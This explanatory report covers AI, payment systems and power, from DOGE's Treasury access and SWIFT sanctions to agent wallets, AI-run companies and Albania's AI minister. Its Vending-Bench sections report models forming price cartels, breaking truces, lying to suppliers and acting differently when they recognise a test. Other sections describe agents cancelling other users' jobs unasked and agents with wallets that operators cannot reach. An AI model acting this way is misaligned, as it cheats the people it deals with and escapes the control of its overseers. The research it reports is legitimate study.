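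The states had also asked Vargas to stop the Treasury from developing automated or manual ways to flag and pause payments. She refused because their case concerned the exposure of their bank details, and their lawyers had told her it wasn't about blocked funding. So for a while the DOGE team could not look at the data, but the Treasury could keep developing the process for holding payments.

The Treasury argued that the two men were its own employees and needed access to do their work. Krause said they wanted to modernise the systems, find fraudulent payments and help agencies carry out the president's orders. Fraud was a real problem, and GAO had criticised the government's handling of it for years. The bureau had given Elez a monitored laptop, which blocked a storage device he tried to connect. Vargas accepted that staff had tried to limit the danger, but she found that the Treasury had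 rushed the process under political pressure. She did not believe its explanation for the hurry, because the president's order gave agencies 30 days to set up their teams.

In March, another federal judge, in Washington, refused a similar request from a group of unions. She found no direct evidence of improper disclosure outside the federal government, according to JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*.

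The restrictions in New York loosened as the Treasury met the court's conditions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, Vargas allowed one new team member access on 11 April, after the Treasury showed that he had completed training and vetting. On 27 May she allowed other DOGE staff access on similar terms. Charalambous (2025), in *Judge allows DOGE to access sensitive Treasury payment systems*, reported that four people gained access immediately, and the Treasury no longer had to ask her about each new team member. Vargas did not want the court to serve as the Treasury's "de facto human resources officer", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge allows four DOGE employees to access Treasury payment system*. The government appealed in July, and the modified injunction was still in force in late November 2025.

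A court cut off access in one day and restored most of it, under conditions, in less than four months. That is fast for litigation, but Elez's access had lasted less than two weeks and had already ended. The public learned about the email in March, and the audits came out more than a year after the events.

In July 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to the Treasury that it had created "unacceptable risks" and asked when it would carry out GAO's recommendations (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They also wrote that Elez had improper access for over a year, which GAO's dates contradict. The states had made a similar mistake when they first sued, alleging, partly on the basis of news reports, that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system. The government later produced evidence against this. The bureau accepted three of GAO's six recommendations and neither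 accepted nor rejected the rest. It argued, for example, that its exit procedures didn't apply to Elez because his employer was the Treasury, not the bureau.

The Treasury case is well documented, but auditors could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access at six other agencies, two of which disputed GAO's right to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

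### Why a central network gives power to governments

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how control over international networks can give a government power over other countries. It starts by observing that many networks grow around a few hubs. If 11,000 banks wanted to send one another payment instructions and each pair needed its own connection, they would need about 60 million connections, but with a central hub they would need only 11,000. A new bank has good reason to join the hub that the others already use, which makes that hub even more attractive.

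A government with legal authority over the hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also refuse access, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government also needs laws and officials that let it demand data or order a company to exclude someone.

The main hub for international payment instructions is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks that connects more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT sends messages but doesn't move money. When a Brazilian company pays an Indonesian supplier in dollars, SWIFT may carry the instruction, but the payment usually consists of changes to accounts at banks in the United States. Someone could therefore interfere with the payment through either the message, which is governed by European law, or the dollar accounts,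 which are governed by American law.

The United States used SWIFT for surveillance first. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly required the company to hand over records. It could do this because SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a centre in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then built a new centre in Switzerland and from 2009 stopped sending copies of messages within Europe to Virginia. The United States needed European consent to see those messages, and got it in 2010 under an agreement that lets European officials check each request. Moving a copy of the records took about three years and gave Europe back some control.

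### Cutting off Iran and Russia

In March 2012, under strong American pressure over Iran's nuclear programme, the EU ordered SWIFT to stop serving Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them within days. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013. But Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States was threatening other buyers with penalties, so it is unclear how much the loss of SWIFT contributed.

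Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and early in 2016 SWIFT reconnected most of the Iranian banks it had cut off. These banks could send payment messages again, but this only partly restored Iran's access to international payments, because many large European banks still refused Iranian business. They refused because the United States had kept some of its sanctions and had fined the French bank BNP Paribas almost $9 billion in 2014 for violating sanctions.

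When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and renewed its sanctions, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. European governments had legal authority over SWIFT, but its members needed access to dollars, so the threat of American sanctions had more influence.

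The measures against Russia were much larger. Within four days of the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies had blocked Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves, almost half the total. In March SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on the EU's orders. The EU at first spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European countries paid for Russian oil and gas through them. Europe's dependence on Russian energy therefore limited how far it could use its control of SWIFT. Sberbank lost access in June.

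The rouble quickly lost about a third of its value. Russia's central bank doubled interest rates to 20% and restricted moving money out of the country, and the rouble recovered within two months. The economy shrank by only 1% or 2% that year, partly because Russia kept earning a great deal from oil and gas. The exclusions and the freeze raised the cost of trade and kept the government from using savings it had counted on, but they did not end the war and fell well short of securing an outcome despite Russia's resistance.

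Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps records of who owns securities and holds the cash those securities pay out. The freeze stopped Russia from using the money, but Euroclear's books still showed what it owed the Russian central bank. Confiscating the money would have meant rewriting those records. In December 2025 European leaders considered a plan to lend Ukraine money backed by these assets, but chose to borrow on the markets instead. Belgium in particular feared that it might have to repay Russia, and other countries might have moved their reserves elsewhere.

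The EU also changed how the freeze could end. Previously, its governments had to renew it unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by blocking renewal. In December 2025 they made the freeze indefinite, and now a majority of them must agree to end it.

### How large are the alternatives?

Being cut off from international payment networks, or fearing it, gave countries a reason to build their own, much as American export controls gave China a reason to make its own chips. In 2014, when Western politicians first discussed removing Russia from SWIFT, Russia began work on a messaging system called SPFS and set up a domestic centre for card payments. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, the centre kept existing Russian cards working inside the country, and cardholders hardly noticed the change.

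International payments have been harder to replace. The figures below are from 2024 unless the table gives another date.

| Network | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Payment messages worldwide | More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries |
| SPFS (Russia) | Messages between Russian banks and some foreign ones | About 550 institutions, some 160 of them foreign |
| CIPS (China) | Payments in yuan | About 175 trillion yuan a year, or $24 trillion |
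| mBridge | Payments in central banks' digital currencies, mostly China's | About $55 billion in total by late 2025 |
| INSTEX (Europe) | Trade with Iran without dollars | One completed transaction before it closed in 2023 |

CIPS, by far the largest of the alternatives, handles roughly $100 billion each working day. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, handles about $1.8 trillion. Many banks also send their instructions to CIPS through SWIFT, so CIPS isn't fully separate from SWIFT. In 2025 the dollar was still on one side of 89% of foreign exchange trades, compared with less than 9% for the yuan.

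An alternative network doesn't help much if its members are afraid to use it. By 2024 Russia and China settled more than 90% of their trade in roubles and yuan, according to Russian officials. But after the United States threatened in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, even in yuan, because access to dollars mattered more to them than their Russian customers did. INSTEX, a European payment channel for trade with Iran, failed for a similar reason, since European companies that sold goods in America would not risk trading with Iran.

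Still, alternatives to the Western payment system have made exclusion from it less severe than it was for Iran in 2012. A country that China is willing to support can now pay for a good deal of trade outside that system, though more slowly and at a higher price. Doing so also makes it more dependent on China, which could refuse access to CIPS in the same way.

### What if an AI system replaced the officials?

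AI could do some of this checking better than people. The inspector general's sample came from about 56,000 batches of domestic payments in roughly two months. Since the bureau's main system handles over a billion payments a year, an average batch must contain around 3,000 payments, too many for a certifying officer to examine individually. In two months of payments, the inspector general found more than 560,000, worth about $23 billion, with obviously invalid taxpayer numbers. Simple software could have caught them, and an AI system might catch subtler errors, such as a contractor billing two agencies for the same work.

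An official's ability to question an order is harder to replace with AI. US law can make certifying officers personally repay an improper payment, which gives them a strong reason to check that it is legal. If they are unsure, they can request a ruling from the Government Accountability Office before they sign. An AI system has no salary, so it would not have the same financial reason to check. The rule that one person must enter a batch of payments and another must certify it would also protect less against misuse if copies of one model did both jobs.

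Replacing Lebryk made national news, but changing an AI system's instructions might take a few minutes and attract no attention. An AI system that required written legal authority for every payment would be no safeguard if the person giving an order could also rewrite that rule.

AI could also make it easier to stop payments selectively. The DOGE team's process looked for four account codes. An AI system could read the name and purpose of every payment and hold, for example, those going to hospitals in states that had sued the government. A person would need a large and willing staff to do this by hand. Automated exclusion can also block the wrong people. Vargas describes an earlier case in which a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit agency's software had flagged his name as a potential match for one on a government list of people who threaten national security.

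An AI system could leave a better record than Krause did, because it could log everything it looked at. If someone later suspected that it had singled out certain recipients, an auditor could review each search. But the auditor would need access to the logs, which GAO could not always get at other agencies.

In international payments, AI would probably replace bank employees before it replaced the governments that vote on sanctions. Banks already use software to flag suspicious payments, and compliance officers decide what to do with them. A charity can try to persuade an officer that a shipment of medicine to Iran is legal. An AI system instructed to avoid any risk of an American fine might reject every such payment, as many banks did after 2016. If most large banks used the same model, its supplier, or a government with authority over the supplier, could cut off a country without any order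 to SWIFT by changing how the model screened that country's payments. The banks might not realise for some time that they were all refusing the same customers.

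## AI agents that hold and spend money

AI systems can screen other people's payments, and AI agents can also make payments themselves. How easily anyone could undo those payments depends on whether the money comes from a person's bank account or from a wallet that the agent controls.

### Two ways for an agent to pay

AI agents today mostly buy things through a person's account. The user connects a card, perhaps with a spending limit, and the agent pays with it. The bank still records the money as the user's. The user can cancel the card, the bank can refuse the next payment, and the user usually has about four months to dispute a card payment that went wrong. But an agent's foolish purchase is harder to dispute than a theft, because the user gave the agent permission to buy.

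On a blockchain, nobody has to open an account for the agent. A wallet is an address on the ledger, and anyone who has its private key, a long secret number, can sign payments from it. The computers that keep the ledger check that the signature is valid and that the wallet has enough money. These checks don't show whether the signer is the owner, a thief or a program.

| Where the money is | Who can stop further spending | Who can reverse a completed payment |
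|---|---|---|
| The user's card or bank account | The user or the bank | The bank, in many card disputes |
| A wallet whose key the user also has | The user, by moving the money elsewhere | Only the recipient, by paying it back |
| A wallet whose key only the agent has | The operator can switch off the agent, but can't get at the money | Only the recipient, by paying it back |
| Either wallet, holding digital dollars that a company issues | The company, by freezing them | Sometimes the company, by cancelling the coins and issuing new ones |

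In all four cases, a court can order the recipient to return the money if the recipient can be found. It can also order a bank to correct its ledger, but a blockchain has no single keeper to receive such an order. If the agent's key is in secure hardware that the operator can't read, the operator may be unable to obey the court even if they want to.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that agents should have their own wallets so that they no longer need a person with a bank account. One argument is that card companies charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which is 300 times the price of a service that costs a tenth of a cent. This is a weak reason to give an agent its own wallet, because a prepaid balance or a monthly bill would also solve the problem.

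More importantly, the proposal would have agents use their earnings to rent chips and buy electricity from many small providers. An operator could not stop such an agent by refusing to pay its bills. Somebody would still own each computer, but the agent could move to another one. Xu acknowledges that nobody can shame, jail or meaningfully fine an agent, and relies instead on its reputation and on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. The contract would both settle disputes and enforce the result, so it would be very important that it contained no mistakes.

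### How Ethereum took back The DAO's money

The DAO was an investment fund that ran entirely as a smart contract on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. In the spring of 2016 investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, and were going to vote on how to invest it. The fund had no managers and no AI. An investor who disagreed with the others could withdraw, and the theft exploited that right:

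1. The attacker's program asked The DAO for its share of the money.
2. The DAO sent the ether before it had reduced the program's balance to zero.
3. The arrival of the ether set off the attacker's program, which asked again.
4. The DAO checked the balance, found it unchanged, and paid again.

The fund paid out before updating the balance, so the second request was paid too. On 17 June the attacker used this flaw to take roughly 3.6 million ether. But The DAO's rules held withdrawn money in a new contract for several weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave people time to act. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

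Ethereum's developers first considered having the network refuse the attacker's transactions, but researchers found that this would let malicious users clog the network. The developers then wrote a new version of the software with a single exception to the rules, which moved all the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a contract that paid refunds. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% supported the change, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether. The outcome depended on which version people ran. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, the new version was adopted by most of the miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger at the time, and the main exchanges followed.

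A minority objected that a ledger was worthless if a majority could rewrite it, and kept running the old software. Their version still exists as Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the coins on that ledger, but they were worth much less because most people treated the new ledger as the real one.

Ethereum's users have refused to make another exception. In November 2017 someone accidentally destroyed a program that hundreds of wallets relied on, freezing about 514,000 ether. Nobody disputed who owned the money, but a majority in another informal vote rejected a proposal to release it. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so many of the people who ran the ledger had their own money at stake. Victims whose losses matter less to those people can't count on the same treatment.

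### A program that nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money comes from. People deposit equal amounts, and each can later withdraw to a new wallet by proving that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022 because criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. Some lawful users of Tornado Cash sued. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, so the Treasury had no power to block them under the law it had used. The court reasoned that a property owner can exclude others, but nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts. The Treasury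 lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling depended on the wording of one law, which Congress could change. The government could also still prosecute people, though convicting them could not shut down the contracts. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

The people who ran Ethereum's ledger had more practical power over Tornado Cash than the court or the developers. By November 2022, services that left out sanctioned transactions were assembling about 79% of new blocks, the batches of transactions added to the ledger. With a new block every 12 seconds, a sanctioned payment would still have waited only about a minute on average. To keep it out altogether, a majority of the people running the ledger would have had to reject every block that contained it, and no such majority formed.

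In 2016, enough of the people running Ethereum agreed to rewrite it that the change took effect, regardless of what the contract's code allowed. In 2022, the US government wanted them to shut out Tornado Cash, but too few agreed.

### If agents ran the ledger

Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022 with validators, who deposit ether for the right to approve new blocks. Validators with more than a third of the deposits can prevent new blocks from becoming final, and those with two-thirds can finalise blocks without the rest. In late 2025 the deposits came to roughly 36 million ether, so a third was about 12 million. An AI agent with its own wallet could make a deposit, because the network does not check whether depositors are human.

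Agents with most of the deposits could block payments they opposed, such as a transfer back to an agent's former owner. They couldn't just give themselves other people's money, because exchanges, shops and ordinary users run software that rejects entries that break the rules. People could also copy the ledger, remove the agents' deposits and continue without them, as Ethereum Classic continued without the majority. The copy would be useful only if enough sellers accepted its coins. Copying is a serious threat to the agents while people run most businesses. If agents also ran the exchanges and supplied most goods, people could still start a new ledger but might find little to buy with its coins.

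A large number of validators would also give less protection if they all used one model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical agents had nine jobs to place in two facilities, one with room for six and one with room for two. In all 24 trials in which the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger facility, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. Thousands of validators this similar might look like a broad majority but in effect make one decision.

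### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* proposes a way for agents to control money that gives governments much more power over the agents. People would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. At present, if one of a million short-lived agents defrauds someone, it may be impossible to work out which agent did it or whose it was. Under this proposal, every action would carry a digital certificate linking it to a company and its registered human owners.

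The owner would give the company's master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission against a public register before making a payment. The paper advises against using a blockchain for this, because blockchains tend to hide users' identities and exclude governments. It argues that the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to work through such companies, perhaps starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

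The arrangement also aims to give the AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money and compute, and a court could take these from a company that caused harm. Managers that gave keys to untrustworthy agents would lose the company's money, and over time such companies would fail. This works only for harms that somebody detects, and a fine won't deter a system that expects to gain so much from the harm that fines would no longer matter to it.

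The register would make it easy to stop an agent, since no bank would accept an A-corp's permissions once they were cancelled in the register. It would also create a new source of power. If most of the economy ran through A-corps, whoever controlled the register could shut down any or all of them within seconds.

*How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps, the AI-managed companies it proposes, would speed up gradual disempowerment. If A-corps succeed, they will accumulate resources, and AI systems could end up controlling much of the economy. The paper replies that without A-corps, the profits of automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Besides taxing A-corps and sharing out the money, governments could ban them from critical sectors, limit each company's size according to its record, or require varied training so that the AI managers don't all have the same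 goals.

This reasonably answers the worry about who gets the money, but it is less convincing about who makes the decisions. People already dispute whether owning a company keeps its owners in charge, and here the managers would be AI systems by design. An owner who disliked the managers' actions could take the money out and close the company. But the paper suggests that the owner of a profitable company might prefer to pay its managers a kind of salary, by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The owner could take back control at any time, but would lose a good income by doing so.

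### AI shopkeepers, real and simulated

Experiments with AI-run businesses give some idea of how well agents handle money now. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. Anthropic later said that its employees had talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

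In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash to approve the shopkeeper's plans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the shop became profitable. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse because reporters manipulated it into giving away everything it had. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that episode and links to a September report that a full-sized shop opened by Andon Labs had no customers and was losing money fast.

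Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, has AI systems invent businesses and run them in the real world. Together, eight of the businesses on its page, including one that prints funeral programmes and one that sells a Santa-themed service, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

The same company's simulated businesses do far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a year of simulated time to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers demand refunds. The model's instructions state that only its final bank balance counts. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515.

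If AI agents keep earning less in real shops than in simulations, companies will have less reason to hand whole businesses to them. That handover is the first step in the argument for a lasting concentration of power, and it would happen more slowly than the simulations suggest. The real shops are poor tests of any later step because they were tiny, their operators could close them at any moment, and nobody depended on them.

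### Price-fixing with an agreement

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several models have machines at the same location and can email one another. The models soon began to fix prices. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

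The cartels tended to collapse. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes a game in which all the models were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. This cut its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and took all of Claude Opus 5's water sales overnight. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. The management sent a standard reply to every complaint and never took action.

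TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals.

Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its competitive games, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about 30 times. Developers can evidently change this behaviour within months. However, Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It once took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its last one had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, although Andon Labs had praised its predecessors for honesty,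 so an operator can't assume that the next version of a model will be as honest as the last.

### Price-fixing without one

The vending machines' emails would give a prosecutor plenty of evidence of collusion, but trading programs may not leave any. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs had useful information about an asset and learned by trial and error how to trade on it. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which made all of them more money at other traders' expense.

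This happened in two ways. In quiet markets, a program could tell from the price when a rival had traded too heavily. The programs learned to hold back as long as their rivals did, and to trade heavily if one stopped, so a program didn't gain by trading heavily first. In noisier markets, the price revealed too little for this to work. The programs tried aggressive trading, lost money a few times by chance, and gave up on it too soon. Because they all learned in the same way, they all made this mistake, which happened to be profitable.

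Theoretical work on shop prices suggests that a ban on threats would not be enough to prevent high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing programs can raise prices. In one result, a seller uses a standard learning program that contains no threats, and a rival maximises its own income against that program. Prices can still end up close to what a monopoly would charge.

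Cartel law generally requires an agreement, and these cases involve none. A regulator could instead test trading programs before approving them, or limit how many firms use the same one. The simulated markets had only a handful of traders that learned slowly by repetition, so the results don't show that real markets already work this way. But they weaken the idea that power stays divided as long as many firms run separate systems.

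### One agent for everyone

Separate agents can also do badly when they need to share something. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements across 77 scenarios. In one, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. The users had different goals and could not all have what they wanted. The researchers tested up to five models in each of four settings:

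- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared a fixed budget of computing. In one scenario they wanted 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text, and had 100 million.
- Four programmers needed their changes to pass tests on shared machines before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents had to move somebody else's.
- Friends placed a joint food order or booked a trip together.

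The coordinator did better than the separate agents in every setting. For the group orders, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in the other three settings. The clinic result is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced, and the other two are percentages of the best possible outcome.

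| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per user | Separate agents after a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Shared test machines | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The agents sharing computing reached only 7% when they could not send messages. Bigger groups also did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while those built on Opus 5 never did.

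Similar agents can get in one another's way even without conflicting goals. In a traffic experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers received the same forecast of what other drivers would do. Of 240 people, 129 kept their average journey under an hour, but no agent did, because the agents all avoided the same road. Mixed groups of people and agents did better overall than groups of agents alone. But when most drivers were agents, the agents had worse journeys than the people, so the users who had delegated did worst.

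Results like these give institutions a legitimate reason to centralise. A hospital might, for example, let each department's agent book operating theatres. If one shared agent would get many more urgent patients treated in time, managers would find it hard to justify keeping the separate ones. But the shared agent, or whoever instructs it, would then decide which patients can wait. A department that disagreed could no longer tell its own agent to argue for its patients, and would have to persuade the operator of the shared one. The same applies to ministries that share a budget and regions that share a power grid, where controlling the shared agent would give someone much more power.

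The remedies in the experiment weaken this case considerably. For the shared computing, the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. This worked even when the leader could only give advice, so no single agent needed control of the computing. At the clinic, the separate agents did better than the coordinator once all of them had better instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere. For the group orders, a leader made almost no difference, but blocking an agent from paying until it had read its messages fixed 73% of the runs in which Opus 5 had previously failed.

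Randomness can also help agents coordinate with nobody in charge. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* tested a rule that gave each agent a private random number and sent the agent to the smaller facility if the number was below 0.22. By simple arithmetic, this would complete about 7.4 of the eight possible jobs on average if the other agents all chose the larger facility.

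An institution can therefore often get most of the benefit of a single agent by giving separate agents good rules. Whoever writes the rules gains some power too, but users can read a rule and object to it more easily than they can inspect a shared agent's judgment. Agents from different companies that meet by chance may have no common rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can assume a leader or extra guidance will exist in such settings. The pressure to put one company's agent in charge would be strongest there.

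### What the simulations leave out

Some models recognise that they are being tested. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its test as Vending-Bench, recalled details from the paper that introduced it, and inferred that its suppliers and customers might be fake. It ordered cautiously and came twelfth. A model may lie more in a test than in real use if it infers that no real person will be harmed, or less if it infers that safety researchers are watching. The cartel results could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

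The simulations also leave out most of what limits a real business. A real company that fixed prices would have to worry about courts, journalists and employees who might report it, whereas the management of the simulated vending machines never responded. Real people are also harder to deal with than simulated ones, as the reporters who emptied the *Wall Street Journal*'s machine showed.

The clinic experiment also doesn't capture dependence, because the researchers could reset the calendar after each run and try another arrangement. A real clinic might lose its fallback, as a grid company can. To test this, someone would have to switch the coordinator off after several years and count how many patients still got appointments.

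## Albania's AI minister and Kazakhstan's AI board member

In autumn 2025, two governments gave AI systems official roles in decisions about public money. Albania made a chatbot called Diella a minister and promised that it would judge bids for government contracts. Kazakhstan gave a system called SKAI a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned holding company that controls the national railway and much of the energy industry. Neither system is known to have made an important decision. Corruption investigations have since involved the agency that runs Diella and the former head of the fund that created SKAI.

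### What Albania's prime minister promised

Diella was launched in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to oversee tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, by assessing each bid independently and objectively. Rama said this would help make Albania's tenders "100% free of corruption".

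The promise was appealing because a program has no relatives to hire and gains nothing from a bribe. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has long pressed it to deal with corruption.

Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to run for parliament to become ministers, so a program can't hold the office in the ordinary way. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the presidential decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him responsible for Diella. Legally, therefore, any power Diella has belongs to Rama.

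A week after the announcement, Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

Diella seems to have done little new since then, and there is no sign that it has decided any tenders. In February 2026, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) described it as still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that by August, Rama was saying Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had yet to explain fully how.

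Anila Bisha, the actor who provided Diella's face and voice, has asked a court to stop the government from using them and is seeking €1 million in damages. She says she agreed to let the government use them for the e-Albania assistant for a year, but never agreed to play a minister. The government says her claim has no basis. If she wins, Diella will need a new face and voice, but the software behind it can stay the same.

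### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, according to a Swiss newspaper report by Anliker. The agency also runs e-Albania, other state computer systems and many of the tenders for them.

In December 2025, a special court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of helping a criminal group control the agency's contracts. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to 5.9 billion lek, or about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance, inflated contract values, and steered millions of euros to companies connected with two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. They also allege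 that officials took kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes.

Prosecutors suspect that members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

Police in France arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi, the last fugitive in the case, on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. In mid-August, IntelliNews reported that the suspects faced charges but nobody had been indicted. A month later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), which marked Diella's first year in office, reported that the agency was still under investigation. Most public information about the case comes from prosecutors, and the accused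 have not yet had a chance to respond at trial.

The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, which makes it hard to accept the strongest criticism, that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement (Sula, 2026, *Albania : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*). Rama may have believed in the project and not known what prosecutors would allege about the agency. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar interviewed by the *New York Times*, pointed out that the government had not interfered in the investigation.

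### What an honest evaluator can't prevent

Even if Diella did evaluate tenders, and nobody could bribe it or tamper with it, people would still write the rules and prepare the bids. Most of what prosecutors describe at AKSHI happened before or after an evaluator compared the bids.

| What prosecutors allege | Would an honest AI evaluator prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Officials inflated the value of contracts | No, unless it also checked prices elsewhere |
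| Officials chose winners in advance | Only in part, since they could write the requirements to suit one company |
| The group threatened competitors | No, because it would see only the bids that arrived |
| The group forced companies to drop complaints | No, because it would see only that they had withdrawn |

Even the scoring can be unfair if the evaluator does everything correctly. Many governments combine price and quality with a formula such as

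score = w × 100 × (lowest price / bidder's price) + (1 − w) × quality,

where w is the weight given to price and quality is a mark out of 100. Imagine that one company offers to do a job for €1 million and gets 70 for quality, while another asks for €1.4 million and gets 90. If w is 0.6, the cheaper company wins by 88 points to 79. If w is 0.3, the more expensive one wins by 84 to 79. There can be good reasons for either weight. But an official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by choosing w, and the government pays €400,000 more. An AI system that applied the formula perfectly would give the result an appearance of fairness.

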